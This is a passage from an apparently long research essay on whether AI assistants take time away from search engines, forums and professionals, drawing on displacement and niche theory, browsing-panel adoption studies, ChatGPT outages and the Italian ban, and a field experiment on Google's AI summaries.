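The estimates also describe only some adopters, because an instrument measures the effect on households whose decision it changed. Here, those are the households that tried ChatGPT because it suited what they already did online. The estimates may not hold for people who would have signed up anyway, such as programmers and enthusiasts. The comparison without the instrument includes these people, and in it productive browsing grew slightly more than leisure browsing. New demands at home may have led people both to adopt ChatGPT and to spend longer on tasks, or ChatGPT may have led them to take on more.

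The most dependable result, also the smallest, is that households one standard deviation more exposed in 2021 increased their total browsing by about 3% more than otherwise similar households, and their leisure browsing by about 4% more. There was no measurable difference in productive browsing. This is consistent with some households saving time on tasks, but it does not show how much.

The panel also cannot show whether they had more leisure, because it leaves out phones, where many people use social media and watch video, and everything that happens offline. A family that switched from watching videos on a phone to watching them on a laptop would seem to have gained leisure time. The panel misses people who ask their questions in ChatGPT's phone app. Its software does not record whether somebody is cooking or has the television on, so it cannot show which activities people cut back on.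 The data stop in December 2024, when ChatGPT accounted for only 0.4% of browsing time. Assistants now do longer and more complicated jobs, so the effect on time could be quite different today.

### Whether people ask more questions

The household data show that adopters used ChatGPT more over time. Between late 2023 and late 2024, the share of households that had ever tried it rose from 9.3% to 16.3%, while ChatGPT's share of all browsing time rose from 0.14% to 0.40%. If adopters browse about as much as other people, ChatGPT's share of their browsing rose from about 1.5% to 2.5%. OpenAI's message counts also rise in the months after people sign up.

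But people can ask an assistant more questions without asking more questions in total. Someone who goes from ten searches a day to four searches and six questions to an assistant is asking as many as before. The growth in messages is therefore consistent with either column of the table. To find n in the worked example, researchers would have to count searches, forum visits and messages to assistants for the same people, and decide when three short searches amount to one long conversation.

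An assistant does not always save time. In a 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks in which AI did part of the work and on 53% of those in which it did most or all of it. A worker may spend as long checking a draft as writing one, or may use the assistant to improve the result rather than finish sooner. In those cases k is close to 1, and any growth in the number of questions adds to the time spent on tasks.

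### Where saved time goes at work

At work, the person who saves time often does not choose how to use it. An employer may fill the saved hour with more work, and there is some evidence that this happens. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses diaries from the American Time Use Survey to compare occupations before and after ChatGPT's release, ranking them by how many of their tasks ChatGPT could help with. Between 2022 and 2023, weekly work rose by 3.75 hours and weekly leisure fell by 3.85 hours for workers at the 75th percentile of this ranking, relative to workers at the 25th.

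They also followed occupations from 2004 to 2023, measuring exposure to AI by the similarity between job descriptions and AI patents. The same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or about half that when they compared each occupation with itself over time. People mainly gave up relaxing, socialising and travelling, while their screen time stayed about the same. The extra work therefore replaced non-media activities, as much of the time spent watching television did in 1965.

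Jiang and colleagues compare this with the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 prediction that more efficient steam engines would increase the demand for coal, because steam power would become worth using for more purposes. If a faster worker is worth more to an employer, the employer may want more of that worker's hours. In support, they find that hours grew more in occupations where AI complements the worker's skills, and where workers had less bargaining power.

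The full 2023 estimate is still hard to believe. An extra 3.75 hours is about 45 minutes a day over a five-day week, in a year when many people in these occupations had hardly used ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues measured what AI could do in each occupation but did not observe whether anyone used it. The most exposed occupations are also largely office jobs, and office routines were still changing after the pandemic. The estimates for 2004 to 2023 are smaller and rest on far more diaries, but most of those years came before chatbots, so these estimates concern AI more broadly.

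*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, in which 33% of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% of workers who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved, so the average saving describes few people well. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) describes another survey, in which about a third of workers who used AI said it cut one or two hours from their tasks. Both surveys depend on people's guesses about how long a task would otherwise have taken.

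The guesses vary widely between surveys. HR Dive reports that more than eight in ten AI-using workers surveyed by the job site Indeed in eight countries said in 2025 that they saved at least an hour a day. The American survey of 2026 suggests far smaller savings, even though assistants had improved by then. The Indeed respondents most often used the time for other tasks and projects, or to improve their existing work. This is closer to the second column of the worked example, where people do more, than to the first.

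Some of the saved time becomes leisure, even during working hours. According to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), AI users increased the share of working time they spent on leisure by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. A single task accounted for about 70% of the time a typical user saved, so a worker who saves time on one kind of report may change little else about the working day.

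The effect on other media depends on which activities lose time and which gain it. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users in Gallup's survey said they had spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work. If they fill that time with other work, search loses it and no other medium gains it. But they may spend some of it online. Fortune (2026) describes a survey for the video-meeting company Zoom in which 70% of workers said AI helped them step away from their screens, and office workers used some of their breaks to scroll on their phones. Zoom sells AI tools and has a reason to publicise such results, but the example shows how some of the time an assistant saves on search could go to social networks.

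## Which sources lose time

Under premise 3, a new source takes time from the sources that serve the same need. This was only partly true of television. Most viewing hours came from activities other than media use, but among the media, radio and cinema at first lost far more time than newspapers did. The premise was therefore a better guide to which media would lose the most time than to where the viewing hours would come from. That weaker version is still useful for thinking about AI assistants.

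### From escape to niches

Two media are functionally equivalent only for a particular need. A radio bulletin can replace a newspaper for someone who wants the football results, but not for someone who wants a crossword. Himmelweit and her colleagues used functional equivalence to explain television's effect on children, and held that a new medium must also meet the need better than the old one to displace it.

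The explanation is easy to fit to either outcome after the event. A researcher can say that comics lost readers because television also offers escape, or that they kept readers because they offer something television lacks. The explanation gives a testable prediction only if researchers list the needs and rate how well each medium meets them before they look at which media lost time.

Niche theory, which the media researcher John Dimmick developed, partly explains which sources lose time. The term comes from ecology, where species that live on the same resources compete most closely. For media, these resources are people's time and money, advertising, and the satisfactions people get from media, which researchers call gratifications. To compare two media, researchers ask people to rate how well each meets a fixed list of needs. They then calculate how many needs each medium serves (its breadth),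 how similar the two sets of ratings are (their overlap) and which medium scores higher (its superiority). The theory predicts that a medium will lose time to a rival that overlaps heavily with it and scores higher, while media with little overlap can coexist.

Dimmick, Chen and Li (2004), in *Competition Between the Internet and Traditional News Media*, also compared online news with older news media on gratification opportunities. These are the features of a medium that make it easier or harder to use when the need arises, such as its opening hours or whether someone can use it while driving. Two equally good sources may hardly compete if people use them on different occasions, which is part of why radio survived television. Opportunities matter a good deal for assistants. A doctor can examine a patient in person, but an assistant can answer a worried parent's fifth question at two in the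 morning, when few doctors would.

Displacement between close rivals can also be partial. Lee and Leung recount an earlier finding by Dimmick's group that e-mail replaced some long-distance calls but not the telephone itself. People tended to keep phoning faraway relatives but to e-mail faraway friends. Even when the message might have been the same, a phone call meets a need between relatives that an e-mail does not.

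Economists have a more exact way to define substitutes. Gentzkow (2006), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, considers a person who can use source A, source B, both or neither. Let u₀ be the value to that person of using neither, and u_A, u_B and u_AB the value of using A, B and both, after allowing for what each costs. Then define

Γ = (u_AB − u_B) − (u_A − u₀)

The first bracket is what A adds for someone who already uses B, and the second is what A adds for someone who doesn't. In a two-source model, A and B are substitutes if Γ is negative and complements if it is positive.

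Suppose A is an assistant, B is a search engine and u₀ is zero. Someone who wants the date of a battle gets a value of 5 from the assistant, 4 from the search engine and 5 from using both. Γ is then (5 − 4) − 5 = −4, so the two are substitutes. Someone buying a boiler may also get 5 from the assistant and 4 from the search engine, but 11 from both, because the assistant suggests models and the search engine finds local prices for them. Γ is then (11 − 4) − 5 = 2, so the two are complements. Whether assistants displace search can therefore depend on the task, even for the same person.

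### Why heavy users of one source use the others too

The user-centred view, which Lee and Leung contrast with displacement, treats this second case as the usual one. Their example is people who watch a film at home after seeing it in the cinema. On this view, an old medium loses time only when it stops meeting its users' needs.

Early surveys of internet users mostly fit this view. *The new media consumers* (2001), which reports a 1997 survey of 2,424 Jewish adults in Israel, found that owners of computers and internet connections used books, other print media and the cinema more than non-owners, although fewer of them were heavy television viewers. In the 2003 Australian Survey of Social Attitudes, people who often got news online read newspapers for news 4.2 times a week, compared with 3.7 times for everyone else, and also read more news magazines. In the United States, Pew Research Center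 (2004) found that people who got news online almost always got it from older media too.

The pattern is not universal. FORRT's *Complementarity in Consumption of News Types Across Traditional and New Media*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a well-known 2004 study that supported the user-centred view. The replication, among internet users in India, had a mixed result. People who looked for health information online also used most other sources for it, but not newspapers or family members.

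Assistants show the more-more pattern too. Southern (2026) reports in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* that Similarweb, which measures web traffic, estimates that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. This is weak evidence against displacement, because someone who has gone from fifty searches a week to five still counts as a Google user. Southern adds that other research finds fewer searches and clicks.

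Even a count of minutes can mislead, because curious people tend to use more of every source. Suppose half of a group are very curious and read websites for 60 minutes a day, while the other half read them for 20. The curious half start using an assistant for 20 minutes a day and cut their reading to 50 minutes, while the others change nothing. A survey would then find that assistant users read websites for 50 minutes a day and non-users for 20, a perfect positive correlation between assistant use and website reading, even though every assistant user reads less than before. Researchers call this selection, because the people who chose the new medium already differed from the rest.

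Statistical controls may not remove the problem. In the Australian survey, the link between online news and newspapers remained after researchers allowed for age, sex, income, education and occupation. But none of these measures a person's interest in the news, which is the difference most likely to matter.

Gentzkow studied this problem using data on newspaper readers in Washington, DC. In the raw data, the *Washington Post* and its free website looked like strong complements, and a model that ignored differences in taste implied that the website added $10.5 million a year to the print edition's profits. But people may read both editions because they like news or because reading one makes the other more valuable to them, and data on their choices alone cannot separate these explanations. Gentzkow therefore used two other kinds of information.

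Two kinds of data helped show whether a newspaper's print and online editions are substitutes or complements. The first was whether people had the internet at work or a fast connection at home, which makes the website easier to read but should not change the appeal of the printed paper. The second was which editions people had read in the past 24 hours and in the past five weekdays. Someone for whom the two editions are complements would tend to read both on some days and neither on others. A news enthusiast who treats them as substitutes would read both often, but on different days.

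With these additions the result changed sign. Gentzkow estimated that the website reduced the print edition's readership by 27,000 a day, about 1.5%, and its profit by $5.5 million a year. Households that paid for a fast connection may also have been keener on news, in which case the method would still understate the loss. The direction of the correction matters more here than its size, because a survey could find that assistant users search and read more than other people even if assistants reduce the use of search engines and websites.

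### The internet as the hard case

Selection cannot explain everything that happened when the internet spread. The internet can do much of what newspapers, television, the telephone and the library do, so premise 3 implies that people should have spent less time on all of them. For several years researchers had trouble finding this decline.

Starting in 2000, interviewers for the General Social Survey asked Americans how much they used the internet and older sources for health information, finding jobs and personal contact. By 2004 the internet had become Americans' main source of information on health and jobs. But their use of television, newspapers and personal contacts for these topics had not fallen, and it was no lower among people who used the internet more. These results contradict the prediction of functional equivalence that a new source displaces older ones that meet the same need.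 They are a closer test of that prediction than total media time, because they compare sources within a single need.

Diary studies found much the same. Six national studies from the United States, Canada, Britain and the Netherlands showed few consistent differences in how internet users and non-users spent their time, even in television viewing, though users read more. A British study that followed people for a year with weekly diaries had similar results. In the American Time Use Survey from 2003 to 2007, the only large difference for people aged 18 to 64 was in paid work. Those who used a computer for their own purposes on the diary day worked about six fewer hours a week than those who did not. They also spent more time reading, shopping and listening to music.

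The lower working time may only mean that people go online at home on their days off, but the difference was nearly as large on weekdays alone. The researchers could not tell whether long working hours kept people offline or time online cut into work.

People probably looked for more information, which would explain the missing loss. Someone who once asked a doctor and a sister about a symptom could now ask both and also read three web pages. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the number of questions grew, and most of the additional questions went to the new source. The internet could then become the main source while older sources lost share but not minutes. Answers to a question such as "where do you get most of your information?" can't show whether a source lost minutes or only share.

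The internet also took up little time in those years. Americans spent almost ten times as many hours a week on television as on home computing, so even if all the computing time had come out of television time, the drop in television's total would have been hard to see. And the losses may come late, as newspapers' losses to television did. A 2009 mail survey of 688 people in northwest Ohio, some of them students, found that the internet's effect on time with older news media was clearest after five years of experience online. People with long experience differ from newcomers in other ways, so five years is only a rough guide.

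The strongest reply to the diary results comes from printed newspapers. *How the Internet Changed the Market for Print Media* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2023) studies 81 Norwegian newspapers between 2000 and 2010. A public programme extended broadband to Norway's municipalities at different times, as funding allowed, and the paper uses this timing as an instrument for household broadband adoption. Print circulation fell by 30% over the decade, and broadband accounted for almost 40% of the fall, or about 12 percentage points.

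Total newspaper readership did not fall, because people who stopped reading on paper read online instead. Two thirds of the growth in online reading went to the newspapers' own websites. This is an unusually clear case of premise 3. Nine in ten of the newspapers already had a website before broadband spread, and none charged for online reading until 2011, so the new source offered much the same articles from the same publisher, free and sooner. Revenue still fell by almost 30%, which shows that an industry can keep its audience's attention and lose much of its income.

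Niche theory can partly explain why the losses were uneven. Readers of the two national tabloids moved to the tabloids' websites. Other national papers lost print readers, but Bhuller and colleagues found no sign that those readers went to the papers' own sites. Local papers declined mostly for reasons unrelated to broadband. Broadband mainly hurt papers with a small share of their local market, and many local papers dominated theirs. Newspapers also printed less sport and entertainment, which readers could easily find online, and more politics and finance. Premise 3 treats each old source as fixed, but a source that is losing time can move to needs that the new source serves badly.

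Broadband, however, explains less than half of the Norwegian decline, and Bhuller and colleagues cite earlier work showing that print circulation in the United States had been falling at almost the same rate since 1980, long before online news existed. So the General Social Survey results were probably not simply a failure of measurement. The internet displaced older sources where it offered nearly the same thing, and for many other needs people added it to what they already used.

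### Whether the lost time comes back

The hypothesis also assumes that displacement is reversible. If an hour of television removes an hour of play and reading, an hour less television should restore it. Mutz, Roberts and van Vuuren (1993) tested this in *Reconsidering the Displacement Hypothesis* with an eight-year panel of children in South Africa, which had no television service until 1976. They found that displacement was asymmetric, since increased viewing pushed out other activities but reduced viewing did not bring them back.

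Let β be the minutes an older source loses for each extra minute spent with a new one, and γ the minutes it regains for each minute later cut from the new one. The displacement hypothesis assumes that γ equals β. Suppose someone starts using an assistant for 30 minutes a day and searches for 15 minutes less, so β is 0.5. A year later, they cut their assistant use to 10 minutes a day. If displacement is symmetric, searching recovers by 10 minutes. If it works as it did with television in South Africa, searching stays at its reduced level and the 20 minutes go to something else.

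The asymmetry may arise because habits changed or because the older activity got worse while people were away. Some of the South African result may also come from growing up, since a child who gave up comics at ten is unlikely to return to them at sixteen. That last reason does not apply to adults using assistants, but the other two do, more strongly for some sources than for others. A search engine works just as well after a user has been away for a year, but a forum may be of little use if the people who answered questions have left too.

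Asymmetry also limits what researchers can learn from taking assistants away. An outage or a ban measures γ, the recovery, rather than β, the main subject of the displacement hypothesis. Even if programmers did not go back to forums during an outage, the assistant could still have drawn them away.

The most detailed evidence on withdrawal comes from *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a diary study in which ten heavy users in South Korea were asked to go without language models for four working days. The participants were aged 22 to 36 and mostly students. They went back to conventional search and found it harder than they remembered, because they had to think of keywords and try several. Some asked other people, and two found this more helpful than an assistant, but many worried about being a burden. Others postponed tasks until the four days were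 over, accepted lower quality or dropped tasks.

So only part of the assistant's work returned to older sources. Time spent on those sources may have recovered faster than the number of questions, since searching took participants longer than asking an assistant. But the group was small and unusual, with ten people whom the researchers chose for their dependence on assistants. Participants who knew the assistant would be back on Friday also had good reason to put things off, which would be harder if the loss were permanent.

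Italy provides a larger test, though a poor one for this purpose. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, and the service returned late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and three other countries. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced Italian programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something, while experienced ones did slightly less routine work. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban but estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% at first.

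The disagreement matters little here, because output on GitHub does not show whether programmers went back to search engines and forums. They could also still use GitHub's own AI coding assistant, and people in Italy made more use of tools that hide a user's location, which let them reach ChatGPT.

When one assistant failed, people most readily looked for another. While ChatGPT was down for much of 10 June 2025, searches for the Chinese assistant DeepSeek rose by 109% and searches for Claude by 95%, according to Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025). One of the Korean participants likewise preferred switching from ChatGPT to a rival, Grok, over asking a person. In niche theory's terms, an assistant overlaps most with other assistants. Outages of a single product are therefore weak evidence about older sources, and people who leave one company's assistant may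 not spend any more time on search or forums.

### Predictions for each need

Premise 3 is easier to apply to assistants if we separate the needs that bring people to search engines, forums and professionals. Seven needs are enough for a first test. In the table, "strong" means that a source meets the need well and is usually available when the need arises, "partial" that it does so in some cases, and "weak" that it rarely does. The ratings are judgements about what each source offers. A proper study would ask users to rate the sources.

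People use search engines both to find facts and to reach websites they already know, and a count of queries doesn't separate the two. An assistant can answer a query like "capital of Australia", but it only adds a step for someone who types their bank's name to reach its website. In a study that UCLA Anderson Review describes, people who adopted assistants took their questions to the chatbot, while their searches for known sites, called navigational queries, held steady.

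Assistants overlap most with forums and professionals in explaining things and advising people on their own cases. An assistant can fit its answer to a person's circumstances and take follow-up questions more easily than a page of search results can. People who want to hear from someone who has had a knee replaced or lived in a particular street still have a reason to visit a forum, although an assistant can summarise what others have written. This may help explain why *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no fall in posts to Reddit's advice communities, while other research had estimated a 25% decline at the programmers' forum Stack Overflow.

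Authority to act is the power to prescribe a drug, certify a document or represent someone in court. The law generally reserves it for qualified people, so an assistant that explains a condition well could send more patients to the doctor for a prescription. Emotional support is the hardest need to predict, because an assistant's main rivals are probably friends and family, whom the table leaves out. Friends and family may also lose some requests for advice, if other people share the Korean participants' worry about being a burden.

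These predictions would look doubtful if people stopped using search engines to reach known sites as fast as they stopped using them for facts, or if forums for personal experience lost as many posts as forums for technical answers. Either result would mean that something other than shared needs, such as habit or convenience, was driving the change. *Are news media substitutes?* (2011) tested premise 3 on two groups of students and found that whether they replaced one news source with another did not depend on how similar the sources were in content or in the needs they served. Their choices seemed to follow habit and ease of access. Students are a narrow sample, and the explanation from habit and access came from a follow-up analysis, but if it holds more widely, an assistant built into every phone could take time even from sources it is a poor substitute for.

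| Need | Search engines | Forums | Professionals | Assistants | Prediction if premise 3 holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | Search engines lose most |
| Reaching a known site | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Search engines keep these queries |
| Explanation | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Forums and search engines lose; professionals lose some questions |
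| Advice on one's own case | Weak | Partial | Strong | Partial | Forums lose; professionals lose simple cases and keep serious ones |
| Others' experience | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak | Forums keep most of their visits |
| Emotional support | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Small losses for forums and professionals |
| Authority to act | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Professionals lose nothing and may gain |

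## Whether assistants replace search engines

Assistants overlap with search engines more than with any other older source, so search engines offer the clearest test of premise 3. If that premise holds, people who take up an assistant should look up fewer facts on Google but still search for "facebook" there to reach Facebook. Three research groups have tracked adopters in American browsing records from Comscore, whose panel Blank and colleagues also used. One group reports that adopters search less, another that they search more for a while and visit more sites, and a third that they search more at first and then much less.

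### Three studies of adopters

All three research groups count someone as an adopter from the first of three consecutive weeks of using an assistant. This leaves out people who tried ChatGPT once and lost interest. The researchers use difference-in-differences to compare adopters with people who had not yet adopted.

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, studied 2,041 people who started using AI assistants between December 2022 and December 2023, when almost no assistant could search the web. Before adopting, they made 32.7 searches a week on average, though half made nine or fewer. In the first three weeks after adopting, they made 18.4 more searches a week than the comparison group. There was no measurable difference in weeks 3 to 19, but from week 20 they made 7.1 fewer, a fall of 21.7%.

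*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) tracked 4,394 people who adopted AI assistants between August 2023 and January 2024, from 12 weeks before adoption to 12 weeks after. Their searches rose sharply at adoption and then drifted down, and the later estimates are too imprecise to show where they ended up. The number of different websites they visited also rose at adoption and stayed higher for all 12 weeks, although the gain shrank. Gholami and colleagues suggest that assistants can complement search, but describe their estimates as changes around the time of adoption, which adoption may not have caused.

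*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses records from October 2024 to July 2025, while ChatGPT was gaining the ability to search the web. The 1,008 households that adopted ChatGPT started from about 35 searches a week. They made 8.8 more searches a week in the first four weeks after adoption, but 13.8 fewer in weeks 20 to 30, a fall of about 39%.

| Study | Adopters | Period of adoption | First weeks | Middle weeks | From week 20 |
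|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla and colleagues | 2,041 | Dec 2022 to Dec 2023 | +18.4 searches a week (weeks 0–2) | No measurable change (weeks 3–19) | −7.1 (22%) |
| Gholami and colleagues | 4,394 | Aug 2023 to Jan 2024 | Brief rise | Gradual decline, imprecise (to week 12) | Outside the study |
| Shi and colleagues | 1,008 | Oct 2024 to Jul 2025 | +8.8 (weeks 0–3) | −5.7 (weeks 4–19) | −13.8 (39%) |

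### Time since adoption

Much of the disagreement comes from how long each study lasted. Gholami and colleagues stopped at week 12, but the decline in searching that Padilla and colleagues found began at about week 20. Within the first 12 weeks, all three studies found a burst of searching that faded. Assistants therefore look like a complement to search in the first month and a substitute in the sixth.

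The burst is probably weak evidence of how assistants affect search. Someone who opens an assistant three weeks running must be at their computer in those weeks, so the definition of adoption selects busy periods. As with the households that Blank and colleagues studied, a change in people's lives may also have led them both to adopt and to search more. Gholami and colleagues found that people made about 6.6 more searches, and visited 2.4 more sites, in a week with one visit to an assistant than in a week with none. The more-more pattern therefore also appears when one person's weeks are compared. Their method removes lasting differences between people, such as curiosity, but people use every source more in a week when they are planning a holiday.

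Padilla and colleagues think the later fall in searching happened because people gradually learned which questions an assistant could answer. They argue that a hidden cause is unlikely, because it would have to have no effect for five months and then cut searching sharply. When they assigned adoption dates at random, the effect disappeared.

The end of a course is one possible cause that fits that timing. Students were among the earliest adopters, and a student who adopted for a spring course would reach week 20 in the summer. Among adopters who used education sites, visits to learning management systems such as Canvas, where teachers post assignments, fell by about 37%, though the result is only marginally significant. Padilla and colleagues suggest that people may have done fewer practice quizzes or finished their work faster. But ChatGPT cannot replace the page where a college posts homework,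 and some of the drop could be from people who had finished a course. Those people would also have had less to search for.

Padilla and colleagues also adjusted for visits to email, shopping and news sites, which they expected assistants not to affect. Without this adjustment, the fall in searches is larger, at 9.7 a week. However, the estimated fall in those visits from week 20 is bigger than their pre-adoption average, with a margin of error twice as wide. The data therefore cannot show whether adopters' general browsing held steady.

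The larger fall in 2025 may reflect ChatGPT's new access to the web, which would have made it more like a search engine. Shi and colleagues compared households that adopted ChatGPT before and after 5 February 2025, when its search feature became available to everyone. In weeks 4 to 19 after adoption, the earlier group showed almost no change in searches, while the later group made 14.8 fewer a week. Shi and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they chose their method of comparison after trying several, and because the two groups were already on somewhat different trends before adoption. The 39% figure rests mostly on the 366 households that adopted before February, because few of the others had reached week 20 when the records ended.

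### Which searches people give up

Premise 3 predicts a difference between kinds of search. Padilla and colleagues could see what people typed into search engines and sorted the searches by form. The table shows the change from week 20 onwards, with 95% ranges calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Type of search | Searches a week before adoption | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All searches | 32.7 | −22% | −43% to −1% |
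| Containing a question word, such as "how" | 3.8 | −33% | −58% to −9% |
| Long | 6.6 | −37% | −61% to −14% |
| One or two words | 5.0 | −29% | −55% to −3% |
| A site's name plus other words | 1.5 | −27% | −49% to −5% |
| A site's name alone | 0.8 | −30% | −69% to +9% |

Padilla and colleagues conclude that informational searches fell and that navigational searches, which consist only of a site's name, did not. The UCLA Anderson Review's account that navigational searches held steady is based on this conclusion. The table supports the fall in informational searches much better than it supports the stability of navigational ones. Navigational searches fell by an estimated 30%, about as much as questions did. People made fewer than one such search a week, so the estimate has a very wide range and is not statistically significant. Navigational searches may have held steady, or they may have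 fallen as fast as the rest, which would count against premise 3.

The drop in searches that combine a site's name with other words is easier to interpret. Someone who types "reddit best guitar" is using Google to find opinions on Reddit, and an assistant can summarize such opinions without the person visiting either site.

People seem to ask assistants somewhat different questions from those they type into search engines. Gholami and colleagues also collected the full text of searches and conversations from 308 American Chrome users, starting in May 2025. In about two thirds of the conversations, users sought information. Of these, roughly 60% involved a request for an explanation, 24% for a summary, and only about 4% for a fact. The search company Semrush compared ChatGPT prompts with its database of search keywords and found that most prompts do not resemble them, according to MediaPost.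 For example, someone who might search for "best project management software" would describe their team and its problems to ChatGPT.

Only about 8% of assistant users' browsing sessions included an assistant, and most sessions still involved a search engine. In sessions where people moved from one to the other without going back, 60% of the moves were from search to the assistant. This would fit a person who looks for something on Google, finds the results unhelpful and asks ChatGPT to explain.

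### The February 2025 expansion

Adoption studies share a weakness in that people choose when to adopt. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied OpenAI's staged release of ChatGPT's search feature, which opened to paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, to free users with accounts on 16 December, and to people without accounts on 5 February 2025. Households that already used ChatGPT without signing in gained web search on a date they did not choose.

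Shi and colleagues compared 945 of these households with 429 that had used Google's assistant, Gemini, but never ChatGPT, and measured how the gap between the two groups changed from the week before the expansion. ChatGPT use rose slightly, by 0.117 sessions a week. The average change in conventional searches over the next 25 weeks was 0.00, but the margin of error was about 3.7 searches in either direction, too wide to give a clear answer.

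The change also varied with how much a household had searched before. Households that had made fewer than about 18.5 searches a week cut them by 3.7, or about 36%. Those that had searched more showed a rise of 2.9, well within the margin of error. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant. Light searchers had used search engines relatively more to reach online tools and brands' websites, and relatively less to reach social media. Shi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT could take over a calculation or a product question, while someone who wants a YouTube video still has to go to YouTube. Consistent with this, visits from search engines to tool sites fell by about 46% after the expansion and those to brand sites by 27%, though both estimates shrink and lose significance under another method.

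Of the designs in the three studies, this one best supports a causal reading. A new job or the end of a course might explain why one household changed its habits, but not why many did after the same date. It is narrower than the adoption studies, however, because it shows the effect of adding web search to an assistant that people already had. It covers only people who had not opened an account. Gemini was also improving in the same months, so if its users were searching less too, the comparison would understate ChatGPT's effect.

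Light searchers' ChatGPT use grew by 0.109 sessions a week, or about one extra session every nine weeks, while their searches fell by 3.7 a week. That is 34 fewer searches for each extra session. A long conversation can replace several searches, but is unlikely to replace 34. Some of the fall may have come from people getting more questions answered in sessions they would have had anyway. Otherwise, the estimate is probably too large, or something else changed for these households.

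Light searchers also cannot account for the large fall among adopters. They averaged about ten searches a week, so if they made up half of the adopters and all of them stopped searching, the average for all adopters would fall by only about five. Most of the 13.8 must therefore have come from heavy searchers, the group that showed no decline after the February expansion. Either starting to use an assistant changes heavy searchers' habits much more than gaining web search does, or part of the fall among adopters has some other cause.

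### Searches and minutes

All three groups count searches or visits, and their main results come from desktop and laptop computers. A household that moved its searches to a phone would therefore look as if it had stopped searching, and one that used ChatGPT only on a phone would count as not having adopted it. Gholami and colleagues also timed whole browsing sessions, but none of the groups measured how many minutes people spend on search engines or assistants. Padilla and colleagues chose not to measure time because people leave tabs open and switch between them, so any estimate depends on arbitrary rules.

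If each search and the reading that follows take three minutes, the largest drop estimated in these studies, 13.8 searches a week, would free roughly 41 minutes. EMARKETER's forecast for active users of generative AI is 32 minutes a day, or about three and three-quarter hours a week. The freed time would account for less than a fifth of that. The comparison is loose because the forecast covers a later year and all devices, but searches would have to take much longer than three minutes to account for most of the time people spend with assistants. Search can lose a large part of its use while most of that time comes from other activities, as most television time did.

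### When the search engine writes the answer

The studies so far treat search engines and assistants as separate. That was reasonable in 2023, but search engines now often show an AI summary, an AI-written answer that usually appears above the links. Google calls its version AI Overviews. A person who reads a summary and leaves has done much the same thing as a ChatGPT user, yet the Comscore studies would record a conventional search.

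Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of Google's AI summaries with a field experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on Chrome to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group of 374, the extension removed any AI summary and moved the links up to fill the space. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

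Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see the summary made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people for whom the extension had removed it. The share of searches that ended without a click to an outside website was 72% with the summary and 54% without. The two groups behaved alike on searches for which Google produced no summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Clicks on advertisements did not change.

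Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where users clicked 0.32 times per search with the summary and 0.60 times without it. Lower down, the summary made no difference. Google decides where to put a summary, so position may partly reflect the kind of question. Across all searches, including those without a summary, clicks fell from 0.64 to 0.52 per search, about 19%.

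A revised version of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, described in Agarwal (2026), reports a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in searches without a click. People who clicked behaved the same way in both groups on the sites they reached. Links inside the summaries brought in only about 8% of all clicks, Agarwal and Sen write in an article on the research. If websites get fewer visits and each lasts as long as before, people spend less total time on them.

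Google itself did not lose searches. People made about 98 searches in the two weeks whether or not they could see summaries. However, the experiment could have missed a 10% change, and two weeks is much shorter than the 20 weeks adopters in the Comscore studies took to change their habits. In the terms of premise 3, the summary substitutes for the pages it draws on, so most of the loss falls on those websites while the search engine keeps its users.

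The experiment also shows how misleading it can be to simply compare sessions with and without AI summaries. Gholami and colleagues found that people visited an average of 17.2 different websites in search sessions with a summary and 12.1 in sessions without one. They suggest that people may use the time a summary saves to visit other sites, but also point out that Google tends to show summaries for complicated questions, which lead people to visit more sites anyway. Both findings could be true because a session is longer than a search, but only the experiment separates the effect of the summary from the effect of the question.

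People seem to have got little from the summaries. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. A third group of 295, whom the extension sent to Google's conversational AI Mode for every search, gave ratings closer to 3. They made 0.36 clicks per search, fewer than either of the other groups, even though Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. Many people in this group dropped out or installed other extensions to get around AI Mode, and those who stayed probably disliked it least. The ratings suggest that many people who wanted a search engine did not accept an assistant in its place, at least in early 2026.

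### How often an answer leads to a website

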